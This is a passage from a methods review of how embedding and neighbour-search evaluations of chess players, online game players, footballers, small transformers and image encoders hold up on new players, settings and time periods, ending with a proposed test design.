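Here aₜ is the move played in position sₜ, and T is the number of moves. The gain from personalising on later moves is 100 × (L_generic − L_personal) / L_generic.

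Carlson fitted vectors for 3,922 club players whose games had not been used in training, holding back the last 15% of each player's moves for testing. The average gain was 1.10%, ranging from 0.28% for players rated 2250–2500 to 1.39% for those rated 1000–1250. The frozen part that interprets the vectors had learned from players rated above 2500, so it carried over to much weaker players.

For another group of new players, Carlson varied the number of moves used for fitting:

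| Moves used | Gain over the generic vector |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.79% |
| About 60 (two games) | 0 |
| 100 | +0.29% |
| 500 | +0.94% |

A vector fitted to only ten moves was worse than the generic one. Starting instead from the average vector of players in the same 250-point rating band gave a gain of 0.81% before any fitting. However, these vectors contained much more information about playing strength, with a linear model explaining 48% of the variation in ratings from them, compared with 12% when the vectors started at zero.

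The starting values of a new player's vector also affect what a neighbour check would find. Before fitting, all new players in a rating band have the same vector, so they are each other's nearest neighbours with a cosine of 1. Readers could mistake this for evidence that the system had recognised similar styles. A vector that starts as all zeros has no direction before fitting, and after ten moves its direction depends on those ten moves. A published neighbour list for new players should therefore give the starting values and the amount of data used for fitting.

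Carlson's gains measure how well the system predicts moves, not whether a player's nearest neighbours are sensible. One could test the neighbours by fitting two vectors for each new player, each from separate games, and checking whether a search with one finds the other among players of similar rating. The search should be repeated without the opening moves, because a favourite opening might be enough to identify someone. Among players rated above 2500, the gain from personal vectors was largest in the first ten half-moves.

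### Identifying players outside the training data

In *PlayerEmbed*, Schneider, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) tested an encoder on new people. Their data comes from DDraceNetwork, an online platform game in which players swing through maps on a grappling hook. The encoder turns 20 seconds of key presses, mouse movements and the character's velocity into a vector of 128 numbers. Training raises the cosine similarity between vectors from the same player and lowers it between vectors from different players.

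The researchers trained the encoder on up to 1,000 "known" players and tested it on these and on 1,000 "unknown" players it had never been trained on. For each player, known or unknown, they averaged the vectors from half of the test data into a reference vector. They used the other half as queries, without splitting any play session between the two halves. A query counted as correct if the most similar reference vector belonged to the same player.

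These are the shares of correct answers, with every player weighted equally. The two-minute queries average six 20-second vectors.

| Players used in training | Known, 20 seconds | Unknown, 20 seconds | Known, 2 minutes | Unknown, 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.899 | 0.222 | 1.000 | 0.636 |
| 400 | 0.890 | 0.471 | 0.997 | 0.823 |
| 1,000 | 0.790 | 0.621 | 0.950 | 0.879 |

If the encoders had been tested only on known players, the one trained on 100 players would have looked best, although it was by far the worst on new players. Schneider and colleagues see a trade-off between specialising in known players and generalising to new ones. But the lower scores on known players may partly reflect the size of the pool, which grew from 100 possible answers in the first row to 1,000 in the last. A larger pool would lower the score even if the vectors were equally good. For new players,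 accuracy rose even though the pool grew from 1,100 to 2,000, so pool size can't explain that improvement. However, more training players also meant more training data, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

The remaining gap between known and unknown players is partly due to pool size, since unknown players had twice as many possible answers. Searching for both groups among the same 2,000 reference vectors would make the pools equal.

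Averaging the references improved accuracy, as averaging the queries had. With a vote among the five nearest individual vectors, accuracy on two-minute queries was 0.913 for known players and 0.832 for unknown ones. With averaged references, it was 0.950 and 0.879. A list of individual neighbours can therefore understate how well an embedding separates people.

The best choice of network can also depend on whether the test players are known or unknown. Schneider and colleagues tried transformers in place of their own design. On two-minute queries, a three-layer transformer did better than a two-layer one for known players (0.931 against 0.921) but worse for unknown players (0.785 against 0.803).

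These results show that the encoder works for new people in a familiar setting, but not that it identifies a person by playing style alone, because the same mouse, settings and favourite maps can appear in both halves of the data. The players in each of four small clusters shared a modified version of the game, and two of these versions appeared to be cheating tools. Testing people before and after they changed their equipment would help show how much the encoder relies on the equipment rather than the player.

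### Predicting how a player will do at a new club

A transfer puts the same footballer in a new setting. Hong and colleagues trained ScoutGPT on the 2021 to 2023 seasons and used it to simulate how 40 transferred players would do at their new clubs in 2025. They measured each player's contribution with VAEP, which values an action by how much it changes the chances of scoring and conceding soon afterwards. The simulated totals had a mean absolute error of 1.25, compared with 1.84 for carrying forward each player's previous season, adjusted only for playing time. The players' actual totals averaged 4.71.

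For Jinsu Kim, the left back from the earlier examples, the simulation predicted 11.63, while the simple method based on the previous season predicted 7.00. His actual total was 11.07. For the centre back Hoik Jang, the simulation did slightly worse than the simple method, with an error of 1.05 against 0.99.

This tests the predictions of the whole model. The simulation combines a player's vector with his role, team-mates, opponents and the state of the match, and never looks up his neighbours. It could predict Kim's total well from how left backs at his new club usually play, even if his own vector contributed little.

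Replacing Kim's vector with other players' vectors would extend the test to his nearest neighbours. One could run his simulation with his own vector, with those of his nearest neighbours and with those of randomly chosen left backs. If the neighbours' vectors predicted his results almost as well as his own and the random ones did much worse, his vector and his neighbours' would share information that remains useful at the new club.

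The comparison with the previous season is also weak. Carrying a total forward does not account for the new team and role, or for the fact that unusually good or bad seasons tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. A fairer baseline would combine the player's past contribution with the average for his role at the new club. Hong and colleagues also chose the 40 players with the most minutes after their transfers, which probably left out many transfers that failed.

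The five players whose individual results are printed account for about half of the total improvement. Removing them from the published averages leaves errors of about 1.35 for the simulation and 1.68 for the simple method among the other 35 players, a reduction of 20% instead of 32%. The simulation still does better, but a paired interval over all 40 players would show how certain that is.

### Descriptions that match only on familiar data

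A summary of a model's vectors can also be accurate on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. To choose the right closing bracket, the model must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. It does this through attention, which compares the current position's vector with those of earlier positions and takes information mainly from the positions with the highest dot products.

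They then simplified the model by keeping only the leading directions of these vectors. With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

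The simplified vectors seem to encode coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. This may leave only one plausible match in a shallow sequence, but in a deeper one, brackets two levels apart look alike, and telling them apart requires finer information. An eight-direction version failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded, although neither was trained on nesting deeper than 10.

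By contrast, when Friedman and colleagues simplified the model by making it attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, the simplified version did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. Someone who studied only that version would have overestimated the original.

Models trained on Java code showed a similar gap. In the worst case, simplifying a single attention component left 75% of predictions on repeated words unchanged in Java, but only 61% in programming languages the model was not trained on. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, so the effect depends on how the test code differs from the training code.

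Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component of a small model at a time, and they did not test neighbour lists. Their result is still relevant because cosine neighbours also depend mostly on the directions with high variance. A neighbour list can correctly show what dominates the vectors on familiar data but miss a weaker feature that the model needs on other data. They acknowledge that fitting the simplification to more varied data might reduce the problem.

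### Does good retrieval predict performance elsewhere?

Results for image encoders are more encouraging. In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) compared 26 encoders trained without labels on ImageNet photographs. They classified ImageNet images by their nearest neighbours, then tested the same encoders on 11 other datasets. The encoders' ranking by nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.84 with their average ranking on the other datasets. The correlation was 0.96 for nearest-neighbour classification of new categories.

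The correlation was clearly lower when the categories stayed the same but the style changed, for example from photographs to drawings. It also reflects only how the encoders rank. An encoder can be the best on both ImageNet and bird species and still be much less accurate on bird species.

More recent work finds that when models already perform well on familiar data, their accuracy there can be a poor guide to performance on new categories. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained image classifiers that scored between 88% and 95% on familiar categories. The models' vectors differed greatly in how well a new linear classifier could use them to recognise other categories. Models whose vectors worked better for this generally had more variation within each familiar category, in directions relevant to the task.

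Neighbour scores on the training categories can improve while the embedding becomes less useful for new categories. For example, if a network gives every dog photograph almost the same vector, a search for dogs will work perfectly, but the vectors will contain little that could separate one breed from another.

Chou and colleagues then compared older and newer published versions of the same networks. Their geometric measures correctly predicted which version would do better on a new dataset in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. They report a 37% success rate for choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy, but that figure appears to cover 180 comparisons, including networks for which the geometry gave no clear prediction. Their published results imply a rate of about 32% on the same 126 comparisons, so the advantage of the geometric measures is, if anything, larger than the reported figures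 suggest.

These findings don't contradict those of Marks and colleagues. Chou and colleagues measured the classifiers' own accuracy, not their nearest-neighbour accuracy, and compared models with similar scores. Nearest-neighbour accuracy can distinguish weak encoders from strong ones but help little in choosing between two good ones. For familiar categories in blurred or noisy images, Chou and colleagues found that ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not always a reliable one.

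The structure of the neighbourhoods may contain more information than the hit rate. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, linked same-class images that were among each other's nearest neighbours and measured the complexity of the resulting networks at different stages of a classifier's training. Lower complexity went with higher accuracy on newly collected photographs (rank correlation −0.88). But the average length of the vectors correlated with accuracy about as strongly (−0.91), and a measure of anisotropy correlated more strongly (0.93). Many properties change steadily during training, so a correlation across stages of one run is weak evidence that any of them would help in choosing between separate models.

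A neighbour test is probably most useful when it includes the expected change of setting. Grisi and colleagues tested 20 pathology models and found that accuracy at identifying tissue from the nearest neighbours had a rank correlation of only 0.56 with robustness across medical centres, measured by the distance comparison described earlier. More robust models lost less accuracy when their training data linked diagnoses to particular centres.

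### Separate tests for items, settings and time

A good test changes one thing at a time. For football embeddings, the tests could be:

| Test | Player | Club | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | In the training data | Same as in training | Unused matches from the training seasons |
| New items | Not in the training data | Seen in training | Unused matches from the training seasons |
| New setting | In the training data | New to the player | Matches after a transfer during the training seasons |
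| New period | In the training data | Same as in training | A later season |

A fifth test can combine all three changes, because a scout often has to judge a new player at a new club next season. On its own, the combined test wouldn't show which change caused a failure.

1. Choose the held-out players, transfers and seasons before training. Remove the held-out players' IDs from every training match, including those in which they appear only as team-mates or opponents. If someone else trained the model, check its training data for overlap. Grisi and colleagues found that Midnight-12k ranked seventh on one set of tissue images but first on another, which came from the collection used to train it.
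2. Use the same pool size and the same number of matches per vector in every test. For a lookup table, fit new players' rows on some matches and test them on others.
3. Report the hit rate within each role, with its chance level and the score for ordinary match statistics. Next to it, report how well the model predicts events in the same matches. If the two diverge, good retrieval is not a reliable guide to performance in that condition.
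4. Choose the layer, the value of k and any corrections to the vectors on separate validation players, then leave them alone.
5. Calculate uncertainty by resampling whole players instead of single queries, as Carlson did.

The results should be reported separately. If the hit rates were 0.40 in the reference test, 0.38 for new players, 0.15 after a transfer and 0.36 in a later season, the search would be failing mainly for players who change clubs, but the average of 0.32 would suggest a modest general decline. The most likely explanation would be that much of the reference score depended on the players' clubs.
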